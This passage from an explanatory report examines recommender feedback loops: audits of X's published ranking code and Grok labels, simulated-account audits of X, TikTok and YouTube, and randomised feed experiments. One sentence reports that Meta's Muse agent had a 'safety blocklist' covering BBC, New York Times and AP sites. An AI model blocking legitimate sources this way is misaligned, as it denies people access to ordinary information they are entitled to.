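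Item descriptions can help for the same reason. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two generative recommenders with two conventional systems over 15 rounds of retraining. Generative recommenders give each item a short sequence of codes, from broad to specific, and recommend items by generating these sequences much as a language model generates a sentence. In each round, a language model chose one of five recommended items for each simulated shopper, with about 5,000 shopping for office products and 20,000 for toys.

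The generative systems generally narrowed what people saw more slowly than the conventional ones. For office products, they also kept different shoppers' lists more distinct. The researchers measured the overlap between two shoppers' lists by dividing the number of shared items by the total number of distinct items across both lists. After 15 rounds, the average overlap was 0.064 and 0.108 for the generative systems, compared with 0.138 and 0.223 for the conventional ones.

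The toy results are less favorable to the generative systems. One finished with the least overlap of any system, at 0.014, but the other finished with the most, at 0.057. By the end, both also concentrated recommendations on a few popular toys more than either conventional system did. Even for office products, one generative system narrowed internally, with the ten most common opening codes covering 27% of its recommendations in the first round and 86.6% in the last.

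The source of the codes also affected how much the systems narrowed. For office products, one generative system narrowed more with codes based on past purchases than with codes based on product descriptions, probably because purchase data reflect popularity. For toys, the other generative system partly showed the reverse. Yang and colleagues ran each set-up only once and did not check their simulated shoppers against real ones, so small differences between systems deserve little weight.

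Platforms can also adjust a model's output. Holzleitner and colleagues found that two methods of re-ranking lists to reduce popularity bias kept working through all 50 rounds on a large film dataset, but only when applied fairly strongly. On sparser data, they sometimes had little effect. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* reports that researchers test most such corrections on just one round of training, and that some that work at first fail after repeated retraining.

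### What happens on live platforms

Research on language models in recommender systems has grown quickly. Park and colleagues counted 4 studies at leading conferences in 2023, 33 in 2024, 40 in 2025 and another 39 by May 2026. Deployment is harder to follow from outside. Yang and colleagues describe generative recommenders as already in large-scale industrial use, and X's transformer-based ranking and Meta's plan to merge language models with its recommenders are consistent with that. Outsiders still can't tell from this evidence how often the models are retrained or how strongly people respond to them.

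There is, however, good evidence that feedback loops operate on live platforms. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a spring 2022 experiment on a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. The platform had asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling people to go to sleep. For about a week, it slightly boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user once they received one.

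The campaign backfired. In a sample of 200,000 people, those in the boosted group used the app 14.75% more at night than the others, and 2.18% more overall. Their night-time use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. Over those weeks, the share of gaming videos in their feeds was 3.9% higher than in the control group, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. These are relative changes, so gaming went from about 3.9% of the feed to 4.1%.

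Luo and colleagues think the campaign revealed an interest in celebrity videos among users to whom the system had seldom shown them. The system had little data on whether these users would like such videos, so routine retraining did not change its recommendations. If they are right, frequent updates alone do not guarantee a fast loop, because a model also needs new information. The lasting effect could partly reflect a new taste, with the celebrities acting as advertisements for related content. But the platform's recommendations stayed different after the boost ended, which is hard to explain unless the system was learning from users' behavior.

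This is evidence that a loop exists, but it doesn't show that AI components speed it up. Luo and colleagues observed one recommender with one update process, and had no slower system or simpler model to compare it with. The Pinterest results concern engagement, not how fast recommendations shift. To measure acceleration, a platform would need to give two similar groups of users the same feed, retrain one group's model daily and the other's weekly, and record how quickly an identical push grew in each. A second comparison, with and without the AI component on the same retraining schedule, would show whether the component raises the gain.

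## What outsiders can inspect once AI components rank the posts

Outsiders need to know what an AI component does before they can judge whether it strengthens a feedback loop. Platforms offer several kinds of information, all of which are called transparency.

Some of what outsiders can inspect explains the system to users. The DSA requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. In August 2026, X began testing a tool that shows people which labels on their account or posts might limit their reach (Hutchinson, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, 2026). A user may learn that X labelled a post as spam, but not what made it look like spam.

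Engineers can read published code to see how a system's parts fit together. With query access to a model, they can submit posts of their choice and record the scores. A researcher could have both the code and query access and still have no evidence of how the system affects people. That evidence comes from studying what users do under different recommendation policies.

Auditors also distinguish two levels of access. With *black-box access*, they see only a system's outputs, sometimes in response to inputs they choose. With *white-box access*, they can also examine internals such as the code and the trained model. Bekavac and Mayer note that black-box methods can show that a recommender behaves in a certain way, but not why. Audits of source code are rare. Of the 176 algorithm-auditing studies in a 2025 review that Bekavac and Mayer cite, only one inspected source code directly, and it dealt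 with news apps.

X is the best case to study because it was the first very large online platform to publish its ranking code in such detail.

### The 2023 and 2025 releases

Twitter, as X was then called, first published its code in March 2023. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called the release "highly redacted, incomplete", though he saw no sign that the code was fake. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, Narayanan noted that Twitter had withheld its trained models and the data behind them. Outsiders therefore could not use the code to find out why Twitter had recommended a particular tweet to a particular person.

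Twitter also stored the weights for different kinds of engagement outside the main code, because it changed them often, and published them in a separate file. Messing found that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, or 150 times if the tweet's author engaged with the reply.

Outsiders could, however, see in the code that Twitter favoured paying users. It multiplied a tweet's score by 4 if the author had a paid blue checkmark and the viewer followed them, and by 2 if the viewer did not.

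X built Grok into its filtering and ranking in a single September 2025 update that added 65,319 lines of code and removed 3,195. Bekavac and Mayer audited this version and published their findings in November 2026. They did not examine the rewritten code that X released separately in January 2026, because X's help pages still referred to the older repository and their work had already begun.

### Tracing the feed backwards

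The 2025 release runs to about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer start with the finished feed and trace each decision back to whatever produced it, rather than reading the code from the beginning. They use X's public statements to choose which parts to look for, such as Grok and paid verification. They then check that the published feed calls each part, and follow its inputs until they find the source or reach something X did not release, which they call a dead end.

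For example, a filter late in the recommendation process removes posts that Grok has labelled as spam, if X has switched the filter on. Anyone can read the filter's code. The label comes from another component, which reads Grok's judgements from a store of saved results and attaches them to each post. But the release does not contain the program that fills the store, the prompt that Grok received or any definition of spam, so outsiders cannot trace the label any further.

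*Inspectability* is how far an outsider can reconstruct a component's behaviour from the material released. Bekavac and Mayer sort components into four tiers.

| Tier | What an outsider can work out | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | Everything the component does | The formula that converts an account's reputation into a score from 0 to 100 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | What it does, but not how strongly | The multiplier for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, which is 0.75 unless X overrides it |
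| III. Interface only | Which signals it produces, but not how | The component that attaches Grok's labels to posts |
| IV. Opaque | Little more than its name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which can get extra routes into the feed |

A single post can depend on components from several tiers. Bekavac and Mayer trace how a paying subscriber's reply reaches a viewer who does not follow that subscriber. The rule that the reply must be less than 48 hours old is in Tier I. The step that supplies the reply is in Tier II because settings outside the code determine which of about 35 possible sources run. The model that predicts the viewer's reactions is in Tier III. An auditor can therefore work out exactly where X inserts an advertisement in the feed, but not why the reply ranked above another post.

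### What the auditors could not find

The audit lists 13 dead ends in the code that the feed uses. Four concern ranking: X's default ranking model, an alternative model, the service that scores how well a post matches a viewer's interests, and the settings behind accounts' reputation scores. Three concern Grok: the process that produces its labels, the label definitions and the topic category codes. Another four are lists or products that X maintains elsewhere, including the evergreen table, an index of evergreen videos, the source of the non-blue verification badges and the system behind a video carousel. The last two are the ranking weights used in production and the switches that turn components on or off. Ten of the 13 are in the two least inspectable tiers.

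The 2025 code has 30 ranking weights, and the published default for each is zero, which would give every post the same base score. X must use other values, but the code allows most weights to be anything from −10,000 to 10,000. Depending on the weights, the code could put either the tomato video or the hose-ban post first.

When X switches on the Grok layer, the layer attaches 13 annotations to each post. Some mark gore, adult content, spam or violence. Others record the post's topic, whether it is low quality and how much it resembles "slop", a slang term for poor AI-generated content. The release doesn't define any of these annotations, and a name can be a poor guide to what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, whose "safety blocklist" included the websites of the BBC, the *New York Times* and the Associated Press.

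Another annotation classifies a post's political leaning as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, it does not affect recommendations, and the auditors found no filter or ranking rule that uses it. However, X can log how many posts of each leaning it has shown a particular viewer. The release does not contain the systems that might use those logs, so outsiders cannot rule out other uses, such as advertising.

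Old code could also have misled the auditors. X rebuilt its feed around a new pipeline but left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository. These refer to 36 settings that the 2025 release does not define, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and a rule that let verified authors bypass a restriction on reaching strangers. Bekavac and Mayer found that the published feed never reaches this code, and that X had defined all 36 settings in its July 2023 release. An auditor who had not checked this might have reported them as secret settings in the live system.

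The check has limits. It covers the pipelines in the published code, which might not match what X runs on its servers.

### What X published in 2026

The code that X released on 20 January 2026 uses a transformer, adapted from an early version of Grok, to predict users' reactions. PPC Land (2026) found that the release included the scoring formula but not the values of the weights. The release also lacked the trained model, its training data and the advertising code, although Musk had promised to publish all the code that determines which posts and advertisements people see. He had also promised an update every four weeks, but the next major one came almost four months later.

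According to xAI, the May update added a small trained model that anyone can run, code for placing advertisements, and a system called Grox, which classifies posts by topic and checks them for spam and other violations. Researchers can use the small model, which has only two transformer layers, to study how the parts work together, but they can't tell much from its scores about how the full model would handle a real post.

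X published much more on 13 August. The Russian news article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the release includes the ranking weights X uses in production, the rules for limiting posts' visibility, and the code for training and running the ranking model.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
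| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to counts of past reactions. X pointed this out the day after some readers concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. X says that a report is, on average, less than a thousandth as probable as a like. By that figure, the predicted chance of a report takes away, on average, less than half of what the predicted chance of a like adds to a post's score.

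These weights can replace the invented ones in the gardener's example. An ordinary share has a weight of 2, so the tomato video scores 10 + 5 + 4 = 19 and the angry hose-ban post ranks above it with 2.5 + 20 + 2 = 24.5. But the tomato video comes first if the predicted chance of the gardener tapping "not interested" on the hose-ban post rises by about 1 in 7,800. Outsiders therefore need both the weights and the model's predictions to know what people will see.

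Some of the audit's findings no longer hold since the new releases. Outsiders now have the main ranking weights, although Antipov notes that some settings vary between experimental groups. The 0.75 multiplier for strangers' posts, which was only a default in the 2025 code, also appears in the production settings.

*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, lists Grox's prompts, the ranking model's trained values and several cutoffs among the omissions. The guide is weak evidence on its own, but it fits Antipov's report that X supplied artificial data and scaled-down versions of the model for experiments. The system still retrieves each author's verification status, but without the trained model, outsiders cannot measure what difference a paid badge makes.

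Auditors would have to check again for unused code, because the live feed may not use all the older code that has returned. The May version contained only Rust and Python. In August, Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reported that about 24% of the code was in Scala, one of the two main languages of the older repository. At least one older component, which groups accounts into communities, had returned.

Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. In July Musk said that X would invite independent reviewers to compare the published code with the code it runs, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Until they do, it is best to treat the published weights as X's own account of its system.

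### Whether AI makes auditing harder

The effect of X's paid checkmark on ranking became harder to inspect between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, anyone could look up how much the checkmark multiplied an author's score. By 2025, X had removed the explicit boosts but still gave the ranking model each author's verification status. The model could have learned to favour paying users, disfavour them or ignore the badge, and nobody could tell which from the code.

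In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, media researcher Gregor Wiedemann argues that Musk no longer needs programmers to write a political bias into the feed, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. The mechanism is plausible, but testing it would require the trained model, which the January release did not include.

The code still contains many rules that outsiders can read. xAI writes in its documentation that it eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning the facts about posts that engineers previously chose for the model. But people still set the weights and the later adjustments. For example, the August code lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and lifts some new posts by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th or 16th place.

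Older systems were also hard to inspect. Twitter withheld its trained ranking model in 2023, along with the training code for most of the models that detected rule-breaking posts. It published labels such as "DoNotAmplify" without showing what triggered them. Bekavac and Mayer place both the 2023 abuse detector and Grok's labelling component in Tier III. They argue that a researcher with access to an older classifier could at least have reasoned about how it separated acceptable posts from abusive ones, which is harder with a language model. This loss affects only researchers who could get that access.

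A language model may label the same post differently each time it runs, much as GPT-4o's guesses at film viewers' ages varied in *EchoTrace*. X generates Grok's annotations once per post and saves them, so the label behind a decision stays fixed. But suppose Grok would call a borderline post spam in 30% of runs, and the saved label is "spam". An auditor who reruns Grok once has a 70% chance of getting a different label and might wrongly conclude that X had tampered with the saved one. With 100 runs, the auditor would see that the case is borderline, so auditors need both the saved labels and permission to run the model many times.

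Frequent updates also make the feed harder for outsiders to inspect, but they long predate Grok's role in it. Musk said in March 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. Over the next two and a half years, the public repository received only two substantive updates.

A language model is easier to audit in one respect. If X granted access, a researcher could write two posts that differ only in the party they criticise and see whether Grok calls one of them low quality. Researchers might also be able to read X's criteria in plain English in the prompt, which they couldn't do with the internal numbers of an older classifier. The new ranking model also suits paired tests because it scores each post independently of the other candidates, so a researcher who edited one post would know that any change in its score came from the edit.

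Platforms can restrict such tests regardless of how their models work. In *The Accountability Paradox*, Burnat and Davidson (2025) find that X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta restricted outside access to data as they relied more on AI. They pair each restriction from 2018 to 2024 with an AI launch less than six months away. The timing is weak evidence about the cause, because large platforms launch AI features so often that almost any restriction would fall close to one. Still, researchers lost ways to study these systems from outside while the systems were changing.

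On this evidence, AI makes auditing harder in some cases. Replacing a written rule with a learned judgement hides the criteria, and using a language model makes individual judgements harder to reproduce. Replacing one undisclosed ranking model with another affects auditing much less. What outsiders can inspect also depends heavily on what a company chooses to release. X's ranking system, for example, was easier to inspect in August 2026, when it used a transformer, than a year earlier.

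### What the auditors ask for

Bekavac and Mayer list requests for the information they needed but could not get. Most of the requests are for documents, settings or test results that X could supply without releasing a full trained model.

| Request | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Grok's prompts, label definitions and performance for each label | What X means by terms such as "spam" and "slop", and how often Grok gets them wrong |
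| A sample of saved annotations | How Grok labelled real posts, including their political leaning |
| Production values for all weights and switches | Which kinds of engagement X rewards and which components are running |
| Scores for matching posts with the author's badge switched on and off | Whether the ranking model favours paying users, and by how much |
| Criteria for selecting evergreen posts | Which material gets extra routes into the feed |
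| The list of systems that receive the political logs | Whether X uses the counts for advertising, profiling or training |
| A list of the code that each product uses | Which parts of a release are live and which are left over |
| Releases that match production versions | When the recommendation policy changed |

The August release meets part of the request for production values. The test of the paid badge is probably the most useful item still missing, because outsiders could learn something about the model's behaviour from it without seeing the model or anyone's data.

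Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. Spammers could use exact safety thresholds to avoid detection, and trained models can contain private information about users. But outsiders cannot judge whether these reasons justify a particular omission. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that vetted researchers request the missing material under the DSA, which neither mentions nor excludes source code.

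### Why complete code would not reveal the loop

If X handed over all its code, every setting and the trained model, a researcher who also had the gardener's data could calculate today's feed exactly, but not the feed three months from now, because that depends on how the gardener and millions of other people react in the meantime.

Outsiders who inspect the code and models can learn only one of the two factors in the loop gain, how strongly the feed responds to people. For example, X could run identical software in two countries, and an auditor who compared the software would find no difference. In both countries, when gardening's share of clicks rises by 1 percentage point, retraining raises its share of the feed by 1 point. But an extra point of gardening posts might raise gardening's share of clicks by 0.5 points in the first country and 0.8 in the second, which would make the loop gains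 0.5 and 0.8. If X then added 2 points of gardening posts in both countries, the shift would level off at 4 points in the first and 10 in the second.

Narayanan similarly argued that, with Twitter's paid boost, doubling a tweet's score does not double the number of people who see it. A higher position brings more reactions, which affect the tweet's later ranking, and the result varies with the tweet and the user. Only Twitter could know the average effect, and only if it had run an A/B test.

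He also argues that data matter much more than code. Two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained separately on two different datasets. Inspecting the finished model does not reveal how much earlier recommendations shaped that data.

Code can still help auditors see which reactions can feed back into recommendations, though not how often people have them. According to comments in the August release, for example, X counts a negative reaction in its rankings only if the person saw the post in their home feed. If a group shares a link to a post in a chat and everyone reports it, those reports should not have the same effect as reports from people who saw it in their home feed.

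Evidence of effects has to come from outside the code. For example, Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that a Stanford-led study of X found that the algorithm wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. The code can then help an auditor locate the cause. If angry posts are common among the candidates, the problem starts with retrieval. If they are rare there but common at the top of the feed, the auditor should look at the ranking model and the weight on replies. To learn whether the problem grows with each retraining cycle, the auditor would also need the linked records that Pedreschi and colleagues call for.

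## Testing a feed with simulated accounts

Outsiders can also study a feed without access to its code by creating accounts and recording what the platform shows each one. A *simulated account*, or sock puppet, is one that a script or an AI agent runs for this purpose. Researchers decide how the account behaves, so they can measure how the platform responds to a defined pattern of behaviour, but not how real users react to what they see.

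### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a researcher opens two accounts on the same day, with the same stated age and location, and plays the same 50 videos on both. The researcher then likes a video about growing tomatoes on the first account and scrolls past it on the second. The second account provides the counterfactual, a feed without the like. If the like affects recommendations, the first account should get more gardening videos than the second.

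Researchers need several accounts in each group to tell the effect of a like from chance, because identical accounts don't get identical feeds. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues ran two accounts that did the same things at the same time. On average, a video from one feed shared 10% of its hashtags with a video from the other, compared with 35% in the 2022 audit they were trying to reproduce.

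*Uncovering the Interaction Equation* (Habib, Stoldt and colleagues, 2024) tested how individual actions affected recommendations on three platforms. YouTube's homepage responded most to likes and viewing, while Reddit's responded almost entirely to the communities an account had joined. X's feed changed only slightly or moderately whatever the accounts did, and following someone had the clearest effect.

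Researchers can also vary a signal, such as age, instead of an action. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes an audit that ran pairs of TikTok accounts in parallel, one for an adult and one for a minor. The two were close in age so that any difference would reflect their legal status rather than generational tastes.

Many audits with scripted accounts change the user's profile and habits at the same time. For example, one script might simulate a 25-year-old man who likes gaming, and another a 60-year-old woman who likes gardening. If gardening makes up 5% of his feed and 45% of hers, the gap could come from their profiles or their habits. A third account with his profile and her habits would help separate the two effects. If its feed were 43% gardening, habits would account for 38 points of the gap and the profile for 2.

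Some audits distinguish simulated accounts only by their behaviour. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with accounts trained on either Republican or Democratic videos. The Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that matched their side than the Democratic accounts did, according to PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*. This is good evidence of how TikTok responded to the two viewing histories, but it can't show whether TikTok would treat two people with the same history differently because of their age.

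### Fourteen personas on X

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) separated identity from behaviour by having a language model run the accounts. They wrote 14 personas using US census data and the Pew Research Center's classification of American political views. One is a moderately conservative Hispanic man from Arizona, aged 30 to 49. GPT-4o received the persona's description with each post and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

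The plan gave each persona 80 accounts in four groups of 20. One group had a profile that matched the persona. Each of the other three changed one trait that X could see or infer: age (from the date of birth), gender (from the display name) or location (from the IP address). For the man from Arizona, this meant an age of 65 or over, a woman's name or a Texas IP address. GPT-4o received the original description in all four groups, so it applied the same tastes.

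The effect of a signal is then a difference between two averages:

effect = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Y is the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts, and E is its average across accounts. The signal changes from s₀ to s₁, while the rule for reacting to posts, π, stays the same. In an audit that gives each type of user a different script, π changes too.

An agent that follows a fixed rule can still act differently depending on the posts it sees. If an older date of birth leads X to show more angry posts, the agent reacts to those posts, and X can respond to its reactions. The measured effect therefore includes whatever the account's history adds over time.

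Morosini and colleagues planned 1,120 accounts, but many failed verification at sign-up and only 826 ran. The experiment lasted from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. Each account was scheduled for eight daily sessions of about ten minutes each. Half were on the For You feed, which X's algorithm ranks, and half on the Following feed, which shows the newest posts first. The accounts recorded more than 200,000 exposures to posts.

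### What the agents saw

The last three columns below give the relative difference between the two feeds. For example, political posts made up 38.0% of the Following feed and about 43.4% of the For You feed, which is 14.2% more.

| Type of post | Following feed | For You feed | All accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
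| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The algorithm showed left-leaning accounts far more toxic posts than the chronological feed did, but made no clear difference for right-leaning accounts. It also showed both groups more right-leaning posts. Morosini and colleagues interpret this as a general tilt to the right, since a feed that matched people's politics would have shown left-leaning accounts more left-leaning posts.

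The chronological Following feed is an imperfect baseline. During set-up, GPT-4o chose whom to follow from X's suggestions, so X's recommendations had already influenced that feed. The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison reflects X's choice of candidate posts as well as its ranking. Right-leaning posts may also have been unusually popular in the weeks after Donald Trump's victory. X has since rebuilt its ranking system, so the figures describe an older version.

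Changing an account's age, gender or location made little difference on average. Two of the 18 average effects were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, where about one would be expected by chance. Accounts with an older stated age saw somewhat more toxic content, and those in more urban states saw less polarising content. Neither result was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

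The averages hid differences between personas. Morosini and colleagues also estimated 252 effects for individual personas, of which 26 passed the threshold, about twice as many as expected by chance. They found evidence in joint tests of some effect for every type of content they measured. The same change could raise exposure for one persona and lower it for another, so the effects could cancel out in the average. An auditor who checked only the averages could therefore miss discrimination against a particular group. But with about 15 working accounts in each group, the results for any one persona are weak, and the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory.

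These tests could also have missed some effects because they measured the gap between the two feeds. If X used a person's age to suggest accounts to follow, the effect could appear in both feeds and partly cancel out.

### Following YouTube's recommendations

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* based its simulated accounts on the viewing habits of real people. The researchers chose 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans. Of these histories, 93 came from people who watched a lot of far-right news and 32 from people who watched mostly centrist news.

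For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The other three followed recommendations. One always chose the top video in the sidebar, one picked from the sidebar at random, and one picked from the homepage at random.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the real person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

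The researchers conclude that people's preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect. This is some of the best evidence for the demand view, but it isn't conclusive. Earlier YouTube recommendations may already have shaped the real viewers' habits. A person might also pick the one extreme video from a mostly moderate list, which a bot choosing at random would rarely do. The results are good evidence that YouTube was not pushing passive viewers towards extremes in early 2023, but weaker evidence about what it helped active viewers to find.

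More recent evidence from TikTok suggests that moderation depends on the topic. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, trained eight accounts on each of four contentious topics. For the next 15 days, a language model picked out videos that matched each account's topic and views, and the account watched and liked them, along with any cooking videos that appeared.

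| Topic | Videos on the topic shown to its eight accounts |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Cooking videos came to dominate the feeds of accounts interested in the first three topics, but in the political accounts' feeds, political videos outnumbered cooking videos throughout. Political accounts mostly saw videos from their own side. The accounts watched every cooking video TikTok offered them, so their own behaviour contributed to the shift towards cooking. The study doesn't directly test the YouTube result because none of its bots continued a real person's habits.

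### Searching for harmful paths

An auditor may not know which habits lead to harmful material. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, designed a program to learn by trial and error which actions move a feed towards a chosen topic and mood. Learning this would take thousands of videos, and TikTok's bot detection interfered, so in the live tests the program simply liked videos that matched and skipped the rest. After about 125 videos, an account seeking sad videos about mental health was getting twice as many of them as an account that only scrolled. Each test used a single account, so the result shows that a user's actions can lead to such material, but not how many people this happens to.

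### When the accounts are a poor stand-in for people

The agents on X behaved oddly. GPT-4o opened the replies to 57% of the posts it saw and liked 6%, but followed an author only 13 times in more than 240,000 decisions. This matters less for the demographic comparisons, because every group had the same habits, but it could matter a lot for the finding about toxic posts. If the left-leaning agents often opened the replies to hostile posts, X may have treated this as interest and shown them more hostile posts. *PersonaAct* (2026) describes an attempt to make agents behave more realistically by basing them on recordings of consenting users.

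A platform may also fail to record an account's actions. Mosnar and colleagues used European privacy law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The viewing histories were almost complete, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same happened to ordinary accounts that used only the website, while actions in the mobile app were recorded as expected. An auditor who used the website and found that likes had no effect might wrongly conclude that TikTok's algorithm doesn't use them.

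TikTok banned five of these accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit there. Researchers can see a ban, but they might not notice if a platform suspected an account and quietly gave it a different feed. The audit would then measure how the platform treats suspected bots rather than ordinary users. A platform may also experiment more with new accounts, even if it doesn't suspect them, and most simulated accounts are new.

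Running automated accounts can breach a platform's terms of service. Morosini and colleagues cite a US court decision that they read as allowing researchers to break such terms. Pecher and colleagues rely on a DSA provision for research into systemic risks. Platforms can also make audits harder by withdrawing technical tools. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that studies of this kind multiplied on YouTube because its data interface supported them, and that it no longer does.

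Results can go out of date quickly. Earlier audits found that following a creator influenced TikTok's feed most, but when Mosnar and colleagues repeated them about three years later, watching a video had the strongest effect. TikTok's apparent political tilt changed too. The 2024 experiments found a tilt towards Republicans, but in January 2026, four of Pecher and colleagues' accounts watched political videos from both sides and were shown mostly left-leaning ones. The change in results does not prove that TikTok changed its algorithm, because the two audits used different methods and Pecher and colleagues suspect that current events played a part.

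### One account's loop and everyone's

Simulated accounts can reveal a feedback loop within a single account. When a simulated account likes a post, the platform can use that like to choose the next posts without retraining its model. Retraining draws on the behaviour of all users, so a few hundred simulated accounts have almost no influence on it. If the behaviour of millions of people changed the next model, an auditor might detect the change with simulated accounts but could not use them to identify its cause.

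Simulated accounts also cannot measure the loop gain. An audit can provide evidence about how the feed responds to behaviour, but the researchers decide how the accounts react to what they see. On X, GPT-4o judged each post without memory of earlier ones, so three weeks of angry posts could not change its tastes. Researchers could write agents whose tastes do change, and simulate whole populations of them to screen a new feed, but the results would depend on the rules the researchers chose. They need experiments with real users to find out how much a feed changes people.

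## Randomised experiments with real users

In a seven-week experiment, each user has two possible outcomes, Y(A) with an algorithmic feed and Y(C) with posts in chronological order. The algorithm's effect on that user is Y(A) − Y(C), but logs can contain only one of these outcomes because the user can't spend the same seven weeks with both feeds. When researchers assign feeds at random, the chronological group shows roughly what the other group would have done without the algorithm, so the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the algorithm's average effect.

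Comparisons without random assignment can be badly misleading. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) scored how closely people's policy priorities matched those of Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. People who already used X's algorithmic feed and kept it averaged 43.3%, while those who already used the chronological feed and kept it averaged 37.8%. This 5.5-point gap can't be attributed to the algorithm alone, because the people who had chosen the chronological feed were also older, more often white and more often graduates. When the researchers assigned feeds at random, switching the algorithm on raised the score by 4.7 points, but switching it off did not lower it. The 5.5-point gap is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if X turned its algorithm off.

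Three large experiments have compared a platform's ranked feed with a chronological one. Twitter ran the first, which Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) analysed in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. Academics and Meta ran the second together during the 2020 US election. Gauthier and colleagues ran the third on X without the company's involvement.

| | Twitter | Facebook and Instagram | X |
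|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the feed | Twitter | Meta, to a design agreed with academics | Participants, whom the researchers paid to stay on one of X's two feeds |
| Sample | 1% of all users, compared with 4% of the rest | About 23,000 Facebook and 21,000 Instagram users | 4,965 US users |
| Duration | From 2016, with results for April to August 2020 | Three months in late 2020 | Seven weeks in summer 2023 |
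| Main outcome | How many people saw political tweets | Political attitudes | Political attitudes |
| Result | Ranking helped the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries | No detectable change | A shift to the right on some issues when people switched the algorithm on, and no comparable change when they switched it off |

### Twitter's control group

When Twitter introduced machine-learned ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of its users, including nearly 2 million daily active accounts, on the chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues compared the two feeds by *reach*, the number of people who had at least half of a tweet on their screen for half a second. An amplification of 50% means someone with the ranked feed was 50% more likely to see a group's tweets than someone with the chronological feed.

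The researchers applied this measure to 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries. In Canada, ranking amplified the Liberals by 43% and the Conservatives by 167%. In the UK, it amplified Labour by 112% and the Conservatives by 176%. Germany was the only country with no statistically significant difference in amplification between the largest mainstream left and right parties. Ranking did not favour far-left or far-right parties over moderate ones.

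For individual politicians, party made no clear difference. Both results can be true because politicians share audiences. Suppose two members of a party both reach the same 10 people with the chronological feed, and ranking doubles each member's reach to 20. The party's reach doubles to 20 if both members still reach the same people, but quadruples to 40 if their audiences no longer overlap.

Huszár and colleagues could not say why ranking favoured the right, but suggest that parties may use Twitter differently. They also warn that Twitter had used earlier differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the algorithm being tested changed over time, partly because of the experiment.

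The analysis covers what people saw but not what they came to believe. The control group had never used a ranked home feed, so a survey of its members could have shown how several years without one affect people's views. No later experiment has been able to measure this.

### The 2020 election studies

Meta recruited volunteers for the second experiment through invitations at the top of their feeds. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports samples of 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, some participants got a chronological feed and the rest kept the usual algorithm. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led the study.

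*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that the change of feed had large effects on what people saw. On Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8%, from a low base of 2.6% of the feed. Political content rose by 15.2%, and posts with uncivil content fell by 43%.

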